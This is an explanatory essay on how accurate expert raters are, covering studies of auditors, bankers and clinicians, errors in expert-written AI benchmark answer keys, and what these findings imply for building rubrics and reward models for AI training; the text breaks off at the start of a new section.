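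The shared error is the same for every auditor who rates a given company, but it varies from company to company. It might come from a textbook rule that leads auditors to overrate companies with a tidy division of duties. Suppose true quality accounts for 35% of the variance in ratings, shared error for 35%, and personal error for 30%.

Two auditors' ratings share the first two parts, true quality and shared error, so they correlate at 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70, the consensus Ashton found. Only the first part reflects true quality, so each auditor's ratings correlate with true quality at √0.35, or 0.59. If there were no shared error and true quality accounted for 70% of the variance, the auditors' ratings would still correlate with one another at 0.70, but their correlation with true quality would be √0.70, or 0.84.

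Averaging several auditors' ratings helps much less when they share an error:

| Auditors averaged | Accuracy with shared error | Accuracy without shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Consensus is 0.70 in both columns, so a developer who has only the ratings can't tell which column applies.

The upper limit on accuracy doesn't depend on this model. A panel's average rating can't correlate with the truth at more than 1. If every expert's ratings are on the same scale, it follows that

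average accuracy ≤ √(consensus + (1 − consensus) / number of experts)

In a large panel the second term almost disappears, and the limit is about the square root of consensus. The limit is 0.84 for Ashton's 63 auditors, 0.62 for the 35 auditors who planned hours in Joyce's study, and 0.43 for Reckers and Taylor's 30 auditors. Low consensus therefore means that the typical expert can't be very accurate, provided there is a correct answer. It is weaker evidence about any one expert, who can be far more accurate than the average.

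### When the best expert agrees least

Alison Ashton asked in 1985 whether consensus implies accuracy in accounting studies, and Keasey and Watson (1989), in *Consensus and accuracy in accounting studies of decision-making*, considered how to measure consensus. The measure matters because a single figure for a panel doesn't show which members agree with the rest. A researcher can instead calculate each expert's average correlation with the others, then check whether the experts who agree most are also the most accurate.

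In the example with shared error, the answer depends on why an expert disagrees. Suppose one auditor is hasty, and has personal error with three times the usual variance. Another has the usual personal error but doesn't follow the misleading textbook rule:

| Auditor | Correlation with a typical colleague | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hasty | 0.55 | 0.47 |
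| Free of the shared error | 0.43 | 0.73 |

A developer who drops the rater who agrees least with the others would drop the most accurate of the three. If all the raters shared the error, the same policy would correctly remove the hasty auditor.

### Auditors who estimated how often errors occur

In *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks*, Davis and colleagues (2000) found that accuracy rose with consensus among some groups of auditors but not others. They asked auditors to estimate how often errors occurred in the accounts of companies in manufacturing, natural resources and banking, a task at which auditors were already known to have only low to moderate accuracy. In manufacturing, accuracy rose with consensus for all the auditors. In natural resources, it did so only for auditors with more than 12 months' experience of the industry, and in banking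 only for those with more than 36 months'.

The newcomers to the two specialised industries agreed with one another but were inaccurate. Their estimates fitted the pattern of errors at manufacturers, which they seem to have used as an educated guess. This is a sensible guess for someone who knows factories better than banks, but if several newcomers make it, they will agree closely and be wrong wherever banks differ from factories.

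A developer could easily end up with accountants from general practice rating AI answers about bank audits. These accountants may agree because they all bring the same knowledge from outside bank auditing, and adding more of them would make the agreement look even stronger.

A developer also can't rely on how sure the experts feel. In *Audit Judgment Confidence* (Pincus, 1991), 114 auditors chose what information to look at and decided whether a set of accounts was fairly presented, in a case based on a real client. Their confidence was not significantly related to whether they were right. With 114 auditors, a correlation of about 0.26 or more would probably have been statistically significant, so any link was likely weak, at least for this one case.

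### Bankers who predicted bankruptcy

Researchers can test experts' judgment against bankruptcy, an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's professional opinion. *A behavioral view of current cost accounting information in predicting failures* (Monroe, 1978) describes the best-known experiment, by Robert Libby. Libby started with 14 financial ratios and chose five that measured largely separate aspects of a company's finances. He showed bankers these five ratios for 30 companies that had failed and 30 similar ones that had not, and asked them which had failed. The bankers were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

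Two bankers who are each right 74% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on about 62% of companies (0.74² + 0.26²). Any agreement beyond that means they tend to be wrong about the same companies. Some shared mistakes are almost unavoidable when everyone sees the same five numbers, because the whole panel will misjudge a company that looks healthy on all five and then fails.

Part of the bankers' error was therefore due to the limits of the information they had. Monroe reports that William Beaver compared 79 failed companies with 79 survivors and found that their ratios overlapped, especially five years before the failure. Edward Altman's statistical formula, also built on five ratios, classified 95% of companies correctly from accounts one year before bankruptcy but only 72% from accounts two years before. The 95% figure overstates the formula's accuracy because Altman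 tested it on the companies he had used to build it.

Later experiments measured how far each ratio moved the bankers' opinions and whether it moved them in the right direction. For example, a ratio that leads a banker to raise the chance of failure from 50% to 75% triples the odds, from 1 to 3. In Monroe's own experiment, the ratios of equity to debt and of income to assets were most useful when accountants had valued assets at current prices, while the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts was most useful when they had used historical prices. So the bankers' accuracy depended partly on a valuation method that other people had chosen. Laitinen and Laitinen (1998), in *Misclassification in bankruptcy prediction in Finland*, likewise concluded that people would predict failures better mainly by checking that the accounts give a true view of the company and by spotting early signs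 of decline.

Libby's 74% also doesn't show how reliable bankers' warnings would be in a bank's daily work, because half of his companies had failed. Stanford GSB's *Beware* describes research in which about 1% of companies went bankrupt. If bankers were 74% accurate on both kinds of company, then among 10,000 companies they would catch 74 of the 100 failures and raise 2,574 false alarms. Fewer than 3% of their warnings would be correct. Tests of expert raters have the same problem if half of the AI answers contain a planted error but real errors are much rarer.

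### Common information

Giving every expert the same extra material can improve each expert's judgment but make the panel as a whole less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2016) tracked how much public information people viewed on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings, before making their own forecasts. Those who viewed more gave less weight to their private knowledge. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the average forecast became less accurate because it no longer included useful private knowledge.

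Suppose the errors of 20 forecasters have a shared part, with a variance of 0.1, and a personal part, with a variance of 1.0. Each forecaster's average squared error is 1.1, and that of their combined forecast is 0.1 + 1.0/20, or 0.15. They then all read the same analysis, which raises the shared variance to 0.5 and lowers the personal variance to 0.2. The forecasters now agree much more closely, and each one's average squared error has fallen to 0.7, but that of their combined forecast has risen to 0.51.

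For AI raters, the equivalent of that analysis might be a model answer shown to every expert before they score. It could well improve each score, but an error in the model answer would affect every score, and adding a second or third rater would offer little protection.

Once outcomes are known, a researcher can estimate how much error experts share. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, modeled how the observable spread of analysts' forecasts and the observable error in their average relate to the analysts' uncertainty and consensus. In the simple model here, the spread reflects only personal error, while the error in the average is mostly shared. If five analysts' forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the average squared error of their mean over many forecasts is 0.09, the shared part is 0.09 − 0.04/5,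 or 0.082. Adding the personal variance of 0.04 gives a single analyst's total of 0.122, about two-thirds of which is shared.

When outcomes are known, an organisation can also give more weight to people with better records. Ashton and Ashton (1985) tried this with executives, managers and sales staff at Time Inc., who forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year. They compared a plain average of up to 13 people's forecasts with four averages that weighted people by their accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the outcomes can weight raters only by their agreement with each other or their reputation.

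### Errors in expert-written answer keys

Hard tests for AI models offer another way to check experts, because other people can work out the answers to many of the questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, which specialists wrote to be difficult for AI. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. A reviewer who reads the author's reasoning and finds it plausible can easily accept the author's mistake, so such approval is much weaker evidence than a second expert reaching the same answer independently.

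Several groups have since re-examined the answers. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used its own tool and outside experts to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research. Ríos (2025) summarises this audit in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. The exam's organisers, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), report in *Humanity's Last Exam* how often experts disagreed with the exam's answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews some of the physics questions. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine six physics tests, including the exam's physics questions and two other tests written by researchers, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt.

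| Audit | Questions | Share with a flaw | What counted as a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, public set | 15.4% | Experts disagreed with the answer |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 of the exam's physics questions | 16% | Wrong or physically impossible answer |
| FutureHouse, in Ríos's account | 321 of its chemistry and biology questions | About 30% | Published research contradicts the answer |
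| Ansari and colleagues | 202 of its physics questions | At least 43% | Wrong answer, ambiguity or missing assumption |
| Ansari and colleagues | 56 CritPt questions | 38% | Same |
| Ansari and colleagues | 50 CMT-Benchmark questions | 60% | Same |

Much of the range comes from differences in what counts as a flaw. Phan and colleagues' figure for biology, chemistry and health is about 18%, but it rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert makes an answer disputed. The higher physics figures include questions that omitted necessary information. For example, one CritPt question didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the answers differed by a factor of four.

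Models can often guess what a flawed question means. Before any corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the CMT-Benchmark answers 61% of the time, although 60% of the questions were flawed. Even if it matched the answer to every sound question, it must have given the expected answer on at least a third of its attempts at the flawed ones. The share of flawed questions is therefore a poor estimate of how often the experts who wrote the questions got the physics wrong.

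Choosing questions that models fail also increases the error rate. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models had failed. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and a model solves 80% of the 950 sound ones. The model fails 190 sound questions and, unless it makes the same mistakes as the experts, all 50 flawed ones. The error rate rises from 5% in the submissions to 21% in the finished test. If the model solves 95% of the sound questions, more than half of the questions in the finished test are flawed.

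Audits that look only at the questions models fail probably make experts' ordinary error rate seem much higher than it is. In an audit by Ansari and colleagues, physicists reviewed 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They blamed the question or its answer in 86 cases and the model in eight. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, experts wanted to change or remove 16 of the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly, but only five of 20 that every model had got right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a much lower error rate, with two wrong answers among 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. However, it checked only questions that at most one model had answered correctly, so it would have missed any wrong answer in the key that several models also gave.

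In the largest revision, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and AI models to review all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and couldn't settle 689. Many corrections changed only the explanation, so the share of wrong answers is much smaller than one might infer from these numbers. On questions where they had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. That is encouraging, but models also helped check the revisions, which may have pulled some answers towards the ones models tend to give.

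One correction by Zhai and colleagues shows how an expert can go wrong by knowing a lot. In one method of speeding up text generation, one model drafts words and another accepts or rejects them. The question was how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer hardware rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always because the question was about the method, not the hardware, though an engineer might still defend the original answer.

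Experts can also repeat one another's mistakes across a test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes many answer keys that wrongly treat depreciation and percentage growth at a "constant rate" as straight lines. If a $10,000 machine loses 10% of its remaining value each year, it is worth $7,290 after three years, but the straight-line answer is $7,000. Experts who made this mistake would all agree on $7,000. A reviewer who checked questions flagged by statistical signals found 16 invalid ones that an earlier expert revision had missed.

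### What disagreement proves

Agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right. Two experts who give the same answers to a set of factual questions could have any score from zero to full marks, though if they answer a question differently, they can't both be right (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*).

Suppose two accountants mark 100 AI answers as correct or incorrect and disagree on 20. On each of those 20, exactly one of them is wrong, so they made at least 20 errors in 200 marks, and their average accuracy is at most 90%. On the other 80 answers, they are either both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. If they were wrong on all 80, their average accuracy would be 10%.

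The same calculation works for the studies of expert raters, as long as each case has a correct verdict. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so on average they can't have been right more than about 89% of the time. GDPval's professionals agreed on 71% of comparisons, which limits their average accuracy to 85.5%. If two raters can choose among three verdicts, both may be wrong when they disagree, so the limit still holds but their actual accuracy may be further below it.

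A majority vote among experts can also be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel lists 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which people judge which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. The vote of one group of human experts differed from the vote of the test's creators on 11 of the 25. If each comparison had a right verdict, at least one group was wrong on six or more. Some of the creators' votes came from a single person, and 25 is a small sample, but either set of votes could have been used as an answer key.

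A developer can sometimes detect an inaccurate rater by comparing only the raters' totals. If one accountant accepts 87 of 100 answers and another accepts 57 of the same 100, they must have disagreed on at least 30, so at least one has made 15 or more errors. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes using totals like these as an alarm. If the developer requires 90% accuracy, the alarm goes off without anyone knowing any of the correct answers. It can't identify the accountant at fault, and it doesn't go off if both accept the same 87 bad answers.

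An alarm could also mean that there is no single right answer, as with psychiatrists who disagree about disclaimers. Corrada-Emmanuel accepts this, and suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should publish the highest accuracy that the disagreements allow. That figure would be more useful than the agreement rate alone, because 80% agreement sounds good even though it means at least one wrong verdict in every five pairs.

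### Where outcomes can check the raters

For some professional work, a developer can get a better test of accuracy than agreement within a reasonable time:

| Judgment | What could check it | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation with one correct answer | An independent solution or computer code | Minutes to days |
| A forecast of quarterly earnings | The company's published results | Weeks to months |
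| A forecast of annual advertising sales | Pages sold | Up to a year |
| Whether a company will fail | Bankruptcy, or survival past a set date | One to several years |
| Whether payroll controls are sound | Errors or fraud that come to light | Often years, possibly never |
| The right discount rate for a valuation | Nothing directly | No outcome |

Some outcomes are known only for the cases on which someone acted. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. In medicine, a biopsy may settle a diagnosis within days, but its reliability as a check depends on the pathologist who reads it, and pathologists disagree too.

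A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by using old cases, as Libby did when he had bankers judge companies whose fate was already known. Lawyers could likewise rate memos on decided cases, and lenders could rate analyses of loans that have since been repaid or gone bad. The raters must not recognise the cases, so it helped that Libby's bankers saw only ratios. It is harder to hide the outcome from the AI model that writes the analysis, because a well-known bankruptcy may be in its training data.

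## Whether experts can say how they judge

When there is no outcome to check, a developer has only what the experts provide, which can be a rubric or ratings of whole answers. Experts base a rubric on what they believe they value, which may differ from what they respond to when they rate answers.

An expert's rubric and ratings can differ, and either can be the better guide. The auditor who believed she was judging separation of duties, but passed every department with more than ten employees, would write a rubric that was better than her ratings. Another auditor might correctly sense that a memo is unsound but give the wrong reason. A developer who knows how much self-insight experts have can at least tell how far a rubric is likely to differ from their ratings.

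### Comparing stated weights with inferred ones

Suppose an auditor rates eight payroll departments from 1 to 10, and the departments cover every combination of three cues:

| Duties separated | Overtime reviewed | New staff checked | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 8 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 |
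| No | No | No | 1 |

Departments that separate duties average 7.5 and the others average 2.5, so this cue adds 5 points to her rating. By the same method, the overtime review adds 2 points and checks on new staff add 1. A regression, which finds the weights that best predict the ratings, gives the same figures. It also works when the ratings are inconsistent or the cases don't cover every combination. Scaled to add up to 100, her inferred weights are 62.5, 25 and 12.5.

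The researcher then asks her to divide 100 points among the cues, and she answers 40, 35 and 25. One common measure of self-insight is the correlation between the two sets of weights, which is 0.89 here. She gave the main cue far too little weight and the smallest cue double its actual weight, but the correlation is still high because it doesn't depend on how widely each set of weights is spread.

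How the inferred weights are calculated matters too. Ashton's 51.4% for separation of duties was a share of variance, which depends on the square of each cue's effect. This auditor's effects of 5, 2 and 1 have squares of 25, 4 and 1, so separation of duties accounts for 83% of the variance in her ratings. Her 40 points look like a serious misjudgment compared with 83%, but the comparison with 62.5 seems fairer, since she was probably thinking of how far each cue moves a rating.

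*Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes these tests as a comparison of two reconstructions, one that a researcher infers statistically and one that the expert supplies. A mismatch can come from a fault in either. With 32 cases and ratings that waver by about one point, a cue with a true weight of 1 point could easily appear to be worth anything from 0.3 to 1.7. The expert may also misread the question and report how much a cue matters in general, rather than how much it affected these ratings. If nearly every department in the sample reviews overtime, the regression will give overtime little weight, however much the auditor cares about it in general.

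### What auditors and doctors know about their own judgments

In Ashton's payroll experiment, the auditors differed considerably in the weights they claimed. Reviewers of accounting research usually describe auditors' self-insight on such tasks as fairly good. But an auditor could look insightful on this task by reciting the textbook rule on separation of duties, which would probably match her own ratings fairly well. A stricter test would also compare her stated weights with the weights inferred from her colleagues' ratings. If her stated weights fit her colleagues' ratings as closely as her own, she knows the profession's rule but not how her own judgments depart from it.

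Expecting a review improved auditors' self-insight in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, but experience may not improve it. *A Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Implementation Evaluation of Internal Control Effectiveness Judgments* had auditors and company managers divide 100 points among six cues, and did not find greater self-insight among the more experienced participants.

Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 research review found that people usually overstate the weight they give to minor cues and understate how much they rely on a few major ones. The psychiatrists who scored AI responses on eight factors may have done something similar, since their scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, making the two almost a single factor. A rubric of 30 criteria is therefore likely to include more than its author uses when judging. That isn't always a fault, because the author may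 have listed things that should count but that busy raters neglect.

One objection to the 100-point method is that people may recognise their own policy, meaning the weights they give to the cues, better than they can state it in numbers. In a recognition test, a researcher shows each person several policies, including the one inferred from that person's judgments, and asks which is theirs. *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992) is part of this line of research.

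*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* tested whether 32 British family doctors could pick out their own policy from descriptions of their own and their colleagues' prescribing. They were no better at recognising the policies they had stated than those researchers had inferred from their decisions. If the stated policies were the truer account of how the doctors decide, the doctors should have recognised them more easily, so this result is a reason not to assume that they are.

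### How much wrong weights matter

When experts describe how they judge, omitting an important cue can damage a rubric more than misstating the weights. A rubric using the auditor's stated weights of 40, 35 and 25 would produce scores for the eight departments that correlate at 0.92 with her own ratings. Weighting all three cues equally would lower the correlation to 0.84. If she forgot to list separation of duties and divided her points 60 to 40 between the other two cues, it would fall to 0.41.

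In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes notes that if one formula gives two unrelated cues weights of 1 and 2, and another gives them weights of 2 and 1, their scores still correlate at 0.80. Including the right cues and counting each in the right direction matters most. Developers therefore have more reason to worry about what experts leave out of a rubric than about the points they assign.

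This reasoning works for criteria that trade off against one another, but not when a single fault, such as a dangerous drug dose, should disqualify an otherwise excellent answer. Experts need to mark the criteria that cover such faults separately.

### The lens model equation

A match between stated and inferred weights doesn't make the weights good. When researchers know the outcomes, they can test that as well by using the lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The model treats the expert's judgment and the true outcome as two things that each depend on the same cues. A researcher fits one regression to the expert's judgments and another to the outcomes, then combines four results in an equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

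accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. The best-known use of the equation is in Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg compared their ratings with the patients' diagnoses.

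| Term | What it measures | Average psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| G | How closely the predictions of the two regressions agree, and so how well the expert's weights suit the task | 0.68 |
| Re | How closely the best weighting of the cues predicts the outcomes | 0.46 |
| Rs | How closely the expert's own weights predict the expert's judgments | 0.77 |
| C | The correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.08 |

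The first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second adds about 0.05. The total, about 0.29, is slightly above the psychologists' average accuracy of 0.28 because a calculation from averages is only approximate.

The equation separates the limits of the information from the expert's errors. Even the best weights for these 11 scores, applied consistently, would have reached only 0.46. The psychologists' poorly suited weights lowered that figure by about a third, and applying those weights inconsistently lowered what remained by nearly a quarter.

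Researchers often call Rs consistency, but it isn't the same as agreeing with one's own earlier judgments. An expert who always reacts the same way to a particular combination of scores is perfectly consistent, but a simple weighted sum will miss the pattern, so Rs will be below 1. C helps detect such patterns. It would have been well above zero if the psychologists had been finding valuable patterns that the regression missed, but it was 0.08, so they were finding a little.

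### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Suppose a developer fits a regression to an expert's judgments and then uses the regression instead of the expert. It follows the expert's weights exactly, so Rs becomes 1 and the second part of the equation disappears. What remains is

accuracy of the model = G × Re

On average, the models' judgments had a correlation of 0.31 with the patients' actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' own judgments. Goldberg built the models without using those diagnoses, yet 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When he built each model on a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the models were still more accurate than their psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

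Goldberg's explanation is that a psychologist who is bored or tired may rate the same profile differently, and these fluctuations can only make the ratings less accurate. A regression fitted to the psychologist's ratings keeps the way they weigh the information on average and removes the fluctuations. It also removes any valid judgment that isn't a weighted sum, so the model is more accurate than the psychologist only when the gain from removing the fluctuations exceeds that loss. For these psychologists, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

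The advantage of models over the people whose judgments they imitate has appeared across many tasks. The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 259 sets of results, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 published version has 249 sets.) People's average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimated accuracy of their models was 0.64. Many of the results came from laboratory tasks, some with novices, so the figures are an uncertain guide to experts.

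In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) considered only tasks that resemble real decisions. They also found that models beat judges, with no clear difference between experts and novices. In six of their seven comparisons for business experts, the model led by 0.02 to 0.09. In the seventh, where agency managers predicted which insurance salesmen would succeed, the model trailed by 0.08. The models' advantage was larger when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or another person's judgment.

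Libby's bankers seemed to be an exception. Dawes reports that they classified 74% of companies correctly, while their models managed 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data because a few extreme values had distorted many of the financial ratios. After he rescaled them, most of the models were more accurate than their bankers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the companies correctly, more than either the average banker or the average model.

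Alpha Architect's *A Field Test of Implications of Laboratory Studies of Decision Making* summarises a 1984 paper by Alison Ashton whose results were less favourable to the models. Ashton compared forecasts of advertising sales that executives at *Time* magazine had made for real budgets between 1977 and 1981 with regressions that used the data available at the time, such as bookings to date. The regressions were more accurate, but the executives had consistently forecast too low. When Ashton corrected both sets of forecasts for their average error, the executives' forecasts were more accurate.

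These regressions predicted sales directly instead of copying the executives, so the study doesn't test Goldberg's idea. It is still a reason not to replace experts too quickly. The executives had useful information that wasn't in the regressions, but their forecasts were consistently too cautious, which hid its value. If some outcomes are known, a developer can remove such a bias with one subtraction.

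### What the expert contributes to the model

If models win because they capture an expert's wisdom and remove the inconsistency, weights taken from an expert should beat weights chosen at random. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this by building 10,000 formulas for each of several tasks, with random weights but with every cue counting in the right direction. Dawes gives the correlations with the true outcome:

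| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The random weights did about as well as the experts' weights or better, and equal weights did best. Consistency therefore explains why the models outperform the experts, and the experts' weights contributed little. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information matters and at coding it, but bad at combining it.

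In one study, cancer specialists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The coded features did predict survival when a regression combined them, so the doctors had seen the right things but combined them in the wrong way. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a model of the doctors' overall ratings as slightly less accurate than the doctors themselves.

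For AI training, this favours asking experts to list criteria and check each one, then combining the results with a formula. Surge AI uses an equal-weight formula, in which the reward is the fraction of criteria an answer meets. Dawes also gives a reason not to fit the weights to experts' overall ratings. He suggests that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights beat equal ones, so a 40-criterion rubric would need 600 to 800 rated answers.

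The evidence comes from tasks in which someone had already reduced each case to a few numbers. But the quality of a legal memo may depend on how its parts fit together, so an expert's overall impression could reflect something that no list of criteria includes.

### How far a reward model resembles a model of an expert

Like Goldberg's regressions, a reward model always gives the same answer the same score. It should therefore also average out raters' day-to-day inconsistencies, and could in principle be more accurate than the typical rater who trained it.

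Some of that benefit disappears when each training example already averages several experts' ratings. The average judgment of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, while a regression model of that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, which left little for the regression to remove. A reward model helps more when each answer has only one rating, because the model then does the averaging.

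Neither kind of model corrects an error that its raters share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about the information, a simulation of them will also weight it badly. If auditors from general practice rated answers about banks by guessing from what they know about factories, a reward model trained on their ratings would learn to apply the same guesses consistently.

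The comparison is also weaker because Goldberg's regressions had 11 weights, one for each score the psychologists saw, while a reward model has billions and learns from the text which features to use. If experts tend to prefer longer memos because they are usually more thorough, the model may learn to reward length. Goldberg also tested his models on patients from the same group, whereas a reward model has to score answers from another model that is being trained to raise those scores.

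### When experts' stated criteria make a model worse

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested experts' stated criteria directly. Nine experts, three in language research and six in the IT industry, scored AI-written business proposals on six dimensions, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Each expert later described their background, their criteria for each dimension and their reasons for scoring several examples. Lin and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.1, a small language model with eight billion parameters, reproduce each expert's scores.

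They compared several methods. Fine-tuning retrains a model on examples. Model editing makes narrower changes to it, and researchers designed it mainly to correct facts. Averaged over the nine experts, the model gave exactly the expert's score this often:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| No information about the expert | 16% |
| A few of the expert's scores in the prompt | 27% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29% |
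| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and reasons | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% |

Adding the experts' stated criteria made the edited model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations.

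The result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks. Editing may be a poor way to give a model a written rule, and a stronger model that reads the criteria in its prompt could use them better. Lin and colleagues were also trying to reproduce individual experts, including their quirks, and stated criteria could fail to do that but still describe good proposals.

The experts' own inconsistency was another limit. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are very uncertain because they could come from as few as eight scores. But if experts match their own earlier scores less than 40% of the time, a model that matches them 33% of the time has little room to improve.

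Lin and colleagues also report that the edited model matched experts on technical validity 36% of the time but on innovativeness only 4% of the time. Their explanation is that technical merit can be judged from the text of a proposal, while judging innovativeness takes outside knowledge and values. Market size doesn't fit this explanation, because judging it also takes outside knowledge, yet the model matched experts on it 34% of the time. Random guessing would also match experts more than 4% of the time on any scale with fewer than 24 points. The model probably scored innovativeness consistently too high or too low, which is a simpler problem than a lack of tacit knowledge.

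### Reasons inferred from ratings

If experts' own explanations are unreliable, a developer can try to infer their reasons from their ratings. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a reasoning model rate the same items as human raters, writing out its thinking before each rating. The model rated each item 16 times, and the researchers kept the first chain of reasoning that ended in the human's rating. They then trained smaller models on the reasoning and the ratings together.

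Kendall's tau measures agreement between two raters as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across eight sets of ratings, tau averaged 0.20 before training, 0.19 after training on ratings alone and 0.28 after training on ratings with the inferred reasoning.

That looks like strong support for including reasons, but the comparison wasn't even. The small models were built to reason before answering, and training on bare ratings taught them to skip that step. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each task when they used reasoning, but pooled the tasks when they used ratings alone. The gap was much narrower where professionals had supplied the ratings:

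| Ratings | Before training | Ratings alone | Ratings and inferred reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional translators | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Expert essay graders | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

In both cases, ratings alone produced more than half of the improvement. There is also no evidence that the inferred reasoning resembles the raters' own. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and a model can reach the same score as a translator for different reasons.

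They also used the reasoning to rewrite the rating instructions. A language model summarised the steps common to the successful chains and wrote a more detailed description of each score. With the new instructions, four leading models agreed better with the human ratings (average tau rose from 0.32 to 0.36) and with one another. The new instructions resemble a rubric that nobody had to write from introspection, and an expert could review them before use.

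In a further test on three tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave the reasoning model the human's rating, then asked it to explain how someone might reach that rating. Instructions based on these after-the-fact explanations still improved agreement, but less than the original instructions did for short stories (0.33 against 0.38) and news summaries (0.17 against 0.19). For chatbot answers, the two sets of instructions performed almost equally. If the same is true of people, experts should note their reasons while they judge rather than in a questionnaire months later.

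Neither study compares a rubric that experts wrote with overall ratings from the same experts. Vanguard's experiment doesn't either, because it compared the experts' rubric with an automatic reward. In a fair test, the developer would randomly split a panel of experts in half and pay both halves for the same number of hours. One half would write and check rubrics, and the other would rate answers. The developer would then train one model on the rubrics and another on the ratings, and experts who had seen neither would compare the results.

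A developer with a small budget can still check a rubric. The experts who wrote it rate about 30 answers as a whole, without looking at their criteria, and an AI grader scores the same answers with the rubric. The developer then asks the experts about the answers where the two scores differ most. If they liked a memo that fails half their criteria, they may name a criterion they forgot to write down, or they may realize that the memo seemed better than it was.

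## Whether more expertise makes a better rater

Developers usually look for good judges by reading résumés, where "expertise" can mean several things. It can mean years of experience in a profession, or a credential, such as an accountant's licence, which shows that the person once met the profession's entry requirements. It can also mean knowledge of a specific task, such as judging a bank's controls over loans, or measured performance on cases that can be marked. A partner who has audited factories for 20 years has the licence and the experience, but may know less about loan controls than a colleague who has audited banks for three.

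Years of experience and credentials are the easiest qualifications to check, but they have proved weak predictors of how reliable an expert's judgment is in fields from medicine to engineering.

### Years of experience in the auditing experiments

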